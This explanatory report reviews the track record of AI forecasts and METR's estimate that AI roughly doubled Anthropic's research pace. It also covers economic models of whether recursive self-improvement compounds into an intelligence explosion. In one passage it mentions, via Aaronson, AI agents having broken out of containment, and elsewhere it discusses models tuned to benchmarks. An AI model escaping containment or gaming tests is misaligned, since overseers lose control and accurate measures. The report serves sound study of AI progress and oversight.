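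Todd found that company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. By that rule, AI should have reached Amodei's prediction of writing 90 percent of code between September 2025 and September 2026. That is roughly right for Anthropic, but nobody has shown that it is right for code worldwide. The rule might soon be tested again, because Amodei said in January 2026 that AI could be doing most of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months.

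The rule does not hold for self-driving cars. In 2019, Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis "next year", but more than six years later it had nowhere near that many. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but companies first had to prove them safe on real roads. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also overestimated climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected about half as much, but the total was 0.01 million tons. Even careful forecasters have often expected too much of technologies that require physical construction and permission.

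Most forecasters expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. But they badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025, based on that month's sales, was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters later predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

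AI revenue can be high while AI's economic effects are small. A hundred billion dollars in sales is only about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and some of those sales are outside the United States. Revenue shows that customers think AI is worth the price, but firms can pay for a tool long before they reorganize around it.

Forecasters also misjudged some dangers. Epoch AI's respondents gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, and the rating rose. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. That seems to have been right, but they overlooked that AI could also reach a high rating by giving meaningful help to people with basic training.

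### How *AI 2027* has been doing

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it gives numbers and dates. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which calculates a pace for each prediction. If a change takes eight months instead of the four in the scenario, the pace is 50 percent. The overall figure, from February 2026, is 65 percent, but it depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the

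 project averaged within each subject first. A simple average gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent.

The scenario expected a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but the authors now think the real lead was two months at most. Their grade for the length of programming tasks depends on which of their forecasts they use. Progress was 104 percent of the pace in their model, but only 66 percent of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

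By summer 2026, the authors had raised their estimate of overall progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. But there is no sign that China has merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

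Outside graders have reached broadly similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, found the scenario's August predictions essentially fulfilled by the end of September, a delay of about a month. Because the scenario came out only in April, that delay means progress ran at roughly 80 percent of the predicted pace. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the scenario's models before publication and expected slower progress, found it farfetched at the time. A year later, they described many of its specific predictions as "scarily close" to events.

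The research uplift has caused the most argument. One of the scenario's authors replied to Second Thoughts that the 17 percent figure in its article described the pace of progress, not the amount of uplift. The figure was low mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. The scenario had AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's estimate is close to that, and Mowshowitz considers it several months ahead of the scenario. But METR's figure covers the whole increase in the speed of progress, only part of which comes from AI.

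Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also expected progress to be slower than in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, not their median. The most likely year can come well before the median if there is a long tail of later possibilities. Slower progress than in the scenario is therefore weak evidence against their views. The gap between the two dates also makes their views harder to prove wrong, so their medians are a better target for critics.

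Those medians have moved a lot. During 2025, the authors' expected dates moved later, closer to FutureSearch's. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but an official shouldn't build a plan around a date that can move by more than a year in a few months.

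Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer near-term predictions, so their record is harder to grade. The lack of any large effect on growth or jobs is as consistent with *AI 2027* as with their view. Their September 2025 remark that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to self-improvement now looks wrong, given METR's estimate 14 months later.

Their prediction that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at geopolitical forecasting now looks less secure too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one system, Cassi, that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. Several such systems now appear to match superforecasters. Matching them doesn't refute the prediction, but a small further improvement would.

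So far, *AI 2027* has been more accurate about what happens inside AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor have been right to expect slow change in the wider economy. The next few years should be a better test, because the two camps' economic predictions diverge once AI can do AI research.

### What a track record can show

Sarma and colleagues warn that too few AI forecasts have been settled to show whose probabilities are reliable. To check whether events a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time, a grader needs dozens of such forecasts on unrelated subjects. Most settled questions about AI come from a few years in which one technology improved unusually fast. Anyone who always predicted rapid progress would look skilled now but foolish if progress slowed.

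People also remember forecasts selectively. The AI Forecast Ledger covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about typical forecasters. Some people get credit for a single good guess. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the mathematics results. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy." Schmidt deserves credit for being right, but one correct prediction isn't enough to show whether he had insight or was lucky.

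In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains that skeptics forget their own predictions too. Twenty years ago, Aaronson recalls, even cautious computer scientists said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment or solved Millennium Problems. Now that both have happened, according to Aaronson, many people deny having doubted it and name a new test. The complaint is fair about anyone who set such a test, but it doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who said in advance that laboratory breakthroughs wouldn't count against their view.

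Grading forecasts against a strict deadline can hide good judgment. The annual State of AI Report has made 78 predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them. Some missed their one-year deadline but came true soon afterwards. The report defends the strict limit because a forecast without a deadline can never fail. For a government, though, a prediction that is a year early may still be a useful warning, while acting on one that is 20 years early could waste a lot of money.

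Test scores are also easier to forecast than real-world effects. A test produces a clear number, forecasters can extend the trend in past scores, and companies try hard to improve them. Epoch AI suggests that its respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had poorer data. High scores may also mean less than they appear to, because test problems are tidier than real research, which can involve millions of lines of code. Predicting scores well is therefore only weak evidence that someone can predict changes in jobs or wages.

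Officials can still use this record. People who follow AI closely have been good at predicting the next year's test scores, and the recent trend is a good check on their forecasts. Company leaders' forecasts about software deserve attention but will probably take longer to come true than the leaders say. Nobody has yet earned much trust on when AI will transform employment, because forecasts of large effects have either been wrong so far or can't be judged yet.

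Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions didn't predict their views on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

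The tournament's next questions can be scored in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. If Bostrom says yes, their Brier scores will be about 0.98 and 0.83. If not, both groups will score below 0.01, and the result will be almost no evidence of which group understood AI better.

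## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI is probably already speeding up AI research a good deal, at least at Anthropic. Outside investigators who spent eleven weeks at the company estimated that its models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that the investigators considered most informative, and the published data also fit less dramatic explanations. Other measures, such as how productive employees feel and how much code they produce, are harder to interpret, although they are easier to obtain.

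### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to AI models, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

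METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so models evaluated on different tests can be compared on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

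That interval doesn't account for METR's choices about how to analyze the scores. Other choices gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

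AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR makes a narrower claim, about well-specified tasks only, and is unsure how closely progress on them tracks ability in the wider world.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. On that estimate, if the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

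METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the investigators found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods have become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's agreement. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

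Outsiders can see the index scores and debate the slope, but the redactions keep them from checking why METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the change. Even full publication might not settle what caused the change, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organizations very uncertain.

METR disclosed other reasons for caution. Halfway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. The public has to trust an investigator that depends on the company's cooperation, although none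 of this shows that the estimate is wrong.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research;
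- the plausible cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

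The public wording matched the central estimate but left out how close the company might be to its threshold. That omission matters because the threshold is supposed to give early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

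In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies use such filings to warn investors about possible events, so the phrase commits Anthropic to little. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Whether Cotra is right depends partly on how much of the doubling AI has to cause. METR's central estimates meet the threshold or come very close if AI only has to be the main cause, but an increase to about 1.7 times the old pace falls short if AI has to double the pace by itself. The answer also depends on the comparison period. METR measured from March 2024, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and METR warns that the earlier rate it used may have been unusually slow. Because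 the policy also covers what Anthropic *expects*, the company could meet the threshold based on an internal forecast that outsiders never see.

### What employees believe

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy, but their answers are unreliable. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for, then compared how long the tasks took. The developers were 19 percent slower with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

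The slowdown result is now dated. The trial used models from early 2025, and some of the developers had little experience with AI tools. METR ran a second trial covering late 2025 but couldn't measure AI's effect properly, because developers liked working with AI so much that they wouldn't do some tasks by hand. That left the tasks they would do either way, which may be the ones where AI helps least. The 40-point gap in the first trial between what developers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to doubt self-reports, although today's users may judge AI's help better.

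Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two measures can differ because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, which adds little value if the project didn't need the display.

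METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could see what two of them had produced and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The respondents also weren't a random sample. Excluding METR's staff and their contacts, only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part.

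Anthropic's surveys have had similar problems. Its February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as part of its evidence that its models couldn't yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that appeared later. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report also relied substantially on non-public evidence.

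A month later, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research explains that, if taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought this very unlikely. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff have since informally put the gain at about twelvefold. METR recommends asking managers instead, since they may judge the value of their teams' work more accurately.

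### What eight times as much code implies

Claude writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, but this figure doesn't show how much faster research is going. If AI took over all the typing and people spent the time they saved checking its work, AI's share would be high and research wouldn't speed up. The share also can't rise above 100 percent, however much better the models get.

Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code is more informative, though it overstates the productivity gain. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much more research the rise implied.

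Suppose coding used to take up a fraction *β* of researchers' time, AI has multiplied their code output by *M*, and the rest of their work is unchanged. In a simple standard model, their research output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. If coding took half their time and AI multiplied their code output by 8, their research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This result hardly depends on how well extra code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce an eightfold rise in code. The time saved on coding then raises their total output by a factor of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so AI need only have made coding about four times faster, and total output rises by a factor of 3.1.

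The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Adjusting for this cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, research output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write programs they would never have bothered with before, or code more than they should because it has become fun.

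Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and it has more than tripled since. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone have made researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because progress also depends on compute for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive. This may be why Anthropic could say in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" a doubling while its staff reported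 a fourfold gain.

Cotra works backward from METR's finding that the pace of progress doubled to estimate the gain in labor that would explain it. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so if better methods caused the doubling, they must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and compute are about equally important for finding better methods, that would take roughly four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers have already used up the easier ideas, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain reported by staff.

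That agreement is weak evidence. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and employees have tended to overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa's and Cotra's estimates of how much labor a doubling requires also differ by a factor of about three, so even a perfect measurement of researchers' productivity wouldn't show how much AI has sped up progress.

### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

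Outside tests measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, so the result doesn't depend on a company's own data. METR updated its results for public models on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast but have become harder to measure.

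One difficulty is that METR has too few hard tasks. It needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, solved some of the hardest in the collection. Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Adding harder tasks takes a lot of work because METR has to know how long they take people. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours each would take 3,200 hours.

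Another difficulty is that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons may have grown quickly in some periods only because models were moving through the easier range.

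The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker when a task requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

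Designing a useful test is a normal part of AI research, so this is direct evidence that AI can't yet do the whole job. It doesn't contradict METR's estimate of a doubled pace, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still decide what is worth doing.

Tasks inside AI companies are also messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. These gaps are a good reason not to read a time horizon as how long a real project AI can take over. The comparison is weaker evidence about Anthropic,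 whose internal work it doesn't cover.

### Acceleration, a one-off gain or better test-taking

AI models' test scores could rise faster even if AI did nothing to help researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation was the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through problems step by step. Scores jumped when these models arrived, and the models then improved two to three times as fast as others. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

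nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun that year, argues that the same thing simply happened later at Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the cause in both cases could be large-scale training of reasoning models.

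This argument would also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, because OpenAI was already moving faster for most of the earlier period. It doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI since then. METR accepts that other factors probably helped start the acceleration and claims only that AI is now the main reason for the faster pace, but its evidence for that claim is redacted.

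Others have suggested that progress jumped once, when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz thinks this explanation was defensible for the public models alone, but not once METR added scores for unreleased ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before. Part of the 1.9 could therefore come from a jump that won't recur, but the remaining acceleration would still be substantial.

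The scores might also exaggerate gains in real ability. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies work hard to train models to do well. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change might not have shown up.

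*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that AI has no scale on which every point represents the same amount of ability, the way every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Without such a scale, one can't say that AI is improving twice as fast. A steeper line on the AECI shows that models are gaining points faster, but the real change in ability could be larger or smaller than the line suggests. The problem is worse near the top of a test, and METR says Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, meaning models already get most answers right.

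These explanations can all be partly true. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the speedup came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, but still concludes that AI is much better at AI research than he had realized. The explanations do make different predictions, which better data could test:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
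|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | Training methods improve faster, and AI produces many of the improvements | How much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of ability each month, and who found each saving |
| One-off gain from new training methods | Each company speeds up once, after adopting the methods, and doesn't speed up again | How much reinforcement learning each company used, and when |
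| Tuning to tests | Scores rise faster than performance on new tests or real projects | Results on tests that developers have never seen, and how long internal projects take |

The data on compute would also avoid much of Lewis' objection, since "half as much compute for the same result" has a clear meaning. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but couldn't publish them.

A company could test this most directly by taking AI away from randomly chosen research teams for a few weeks and comparing their progress with that of its other teams. METR has proposed a similar, smaller experiment in which some survey respondents would actually lose access to AI for a month. A leading AI company would probably refuse to run such a test because it would slow the company's research, especially if AI is making its researchers several times as productive.

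## Whether the speed-up will compound

AI could double the pace of AI research without the speed-up compounding. Each improvement in AI makes research faster, but it also uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find. The pace keeps rising only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists have a simple model of this balance, but its key numbers are so uncertain that published estimates can support either outcome.

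### Help against difficulty

Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to," and *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta, unrelated to the coding share in Kwa's formula) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever larger research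 effort.

If AI does the research, research effort (*R*) grows as the software (*A*) improves. When *R* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). That rate rises if *λ* is greater than *β*, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if *λ* is smaller.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, so effort combines labor *L* (human or AI) with compute *C*:

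*R* = *L*^*α* × *C*^(1 − *α*)

Here *α* (alpha) is the weight of labor. If AI multiplies the labor but the company gets no more chips, growth accelerates only when *αλ* is greater than *β*. For example, suppose that *λ* = 1.5, *β* = 1, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months.

| | Only labor matters (*α* = 1) | Labor and compute matter equally (*α* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *αλ* compared with *β* | 1.5 against 1 | 0.75 against 1 |
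| Second doubling takes | 8.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling takes | 6 months | 17 months |
| Fourth doubling takes | 4.2 months | 20.2 months |

In the left column, each doubling takes less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months. Some resource would run out before then, but the years leading up to it would still be extraordinary. In the right column, progress slows even though AI does all the labor.

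Growing compute changes the second case. If compute grows at a steady rate, software ends up doubling three times for every doubling of compute. If human researchers did the work instead, and their numbers grew as fast as compute, software would double only 1.5 times. Automation therefore doubles the pace of software progress, and the pace then levels off. A measured doubling like the one at Anthropic is consistent with both that outcome and an explosion.

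Revenue from better AI might also pay for more chips. If compute grew in proportion to *A*, the condition would again be that *λ* is greater than *β*. But companies need time to raise money and build data centers, so Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly and leave it out of their main estimate.

The model also assumes that AI supplies nearly all the labor, which it doesn't yet. In a simple forecast from February 2026, included in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa put 99 percent automation of AI research at about 2032.

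### Cotra's calculation

Cotra makes the boldest recent argument that the speedup could compound. It rests on Cotra's estimate, based on Anthropic's doubled pace, that AI has made the company's researchers about ten times as productive.

A model's ability depends on software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add up. If software normally provides a fraction *s* of progress and compute keeps growing as before, software must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which corresponds to a software share between a half and two-thirds. Because METR's estimates are uncertain, Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times.

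This part of the calculation is well supported. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in *My picture of the present in AI* that software provides perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress, which gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have dominated recent progress, which favors the lower end.

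Cotra next calculates that making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast would take 4 to 9 times as much labor. This calculation gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so software progress rises with the square root of labor. Greenblatt's formula gives labor a weight of 0.55, so the same speed-up would take 3.5 to 7.4 times as much labor.

The more doubtful assumption is that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Accounting for the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half. The effect on Cotra's estimate is also large. If software is improving 2.5 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies 5.3 times as much labor. But if experiment compute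 is also twice what the old trend predicted, labor need only have tripled.

Public spending figures can't show whether the speed-up will compound. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. That total doesn't separate spending on experiments from spending on serving customers.

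Cotra's last adjustment brings the speed-up to about ten times, to allow for ideas getting harder to find during months of faster progress. This adjustment is the least certain because it depends on *β*. Cotra uses "ten times" to mean that researchers work as if they lived ten days for every day outside, which a company couldn't achieve by hiring ten times as many people.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The calculation's assumptions make compounding harder, because with equal weights, ten times the labor makes software progress only about 3.2 times as fast. If labor grows in proportion to *A* and compute is fixed, growth accelerates only if *λ* is more than twice *β*. But labor might grow faster than *A*, because a modest improvement that let AI take over a whole stage of research could multiply the available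 labor several times. The extrapolation therefore depends on how much research labor each improvement in AI adds.

### What the estimates imply

METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, with seven other economists, tried to estimate whether the speed-up will compound in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, released in July 2026 and revised in September. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. When progress is steady, *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1.

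On those figures, AI progress accelerates by itself if each extra index point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8, the gain was 16 points. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true increase per point even lower.

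The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate that software efficiency triples each year, which comes from a 2024 study of pretraining alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold yearly gain, and Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole training process is tenfold. The table puts these two estimates into the same formula and still assumes that research effort triples each year.

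| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *λ*/*β* | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15.4% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7.3% |

The reported gain, 8.7 percent before rounding, is just below the sixfold threshold and above the tenfold one. But staff were reporting their own output, and research also needs compute. If labor accounts for half of research effort, the gain drops to 4.3 percent a point, below all three thresholds. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would lower *λ*/*β*. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

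The gain per point is probably rising, too. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Today's figure could therefore be much higher than the average since early 2025. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

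Kaplan's December article contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes post-training. If the models needed less compute than outsiders thought, recent software progress was probably faster than they estimated, which makes compounding more plausible. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to expect *α* to be well below 1.

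Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had published its models' pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model, before post-training, predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The spread of reasoning models can't easily explain this, because the loss is measured before the reinforcement learning that produces them. Larger training runs could explain it, and so could training data that more closely resembled the test text, which came from OpenAI's own code. If progress were compounding, the curve would keep getting steeper, and a single change of slope doesn't prove that it will.

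### The case for lasting bottlenecks

In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O’Shei (2026) replies to Cotra that a team can now write and debug its tests in hours, but still has to wait for the cluster time, power and clean data needed to run them.

The bottleneck could be tighter than the formula for *R* suggests, because the formula keeps *α* fixed. If labor and compute work only in combination, like cooks and ovens, extra labor eventually adds nothing and progress depends on compute alone. If AI can replace experiments with careful thought, the bottleneck loosens as labor becomes plentiful. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to find out which is true. Labor could easily replace compute in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another version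 that allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models.

Compute may also stop growing so quickly. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled three more times, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year, or roughly 8 percent of American GDP. Local opposition is already a problem for the industry, and developers canceled at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. But the model assumes that software alone can't drive an explosion, so it can't be evidence against one.

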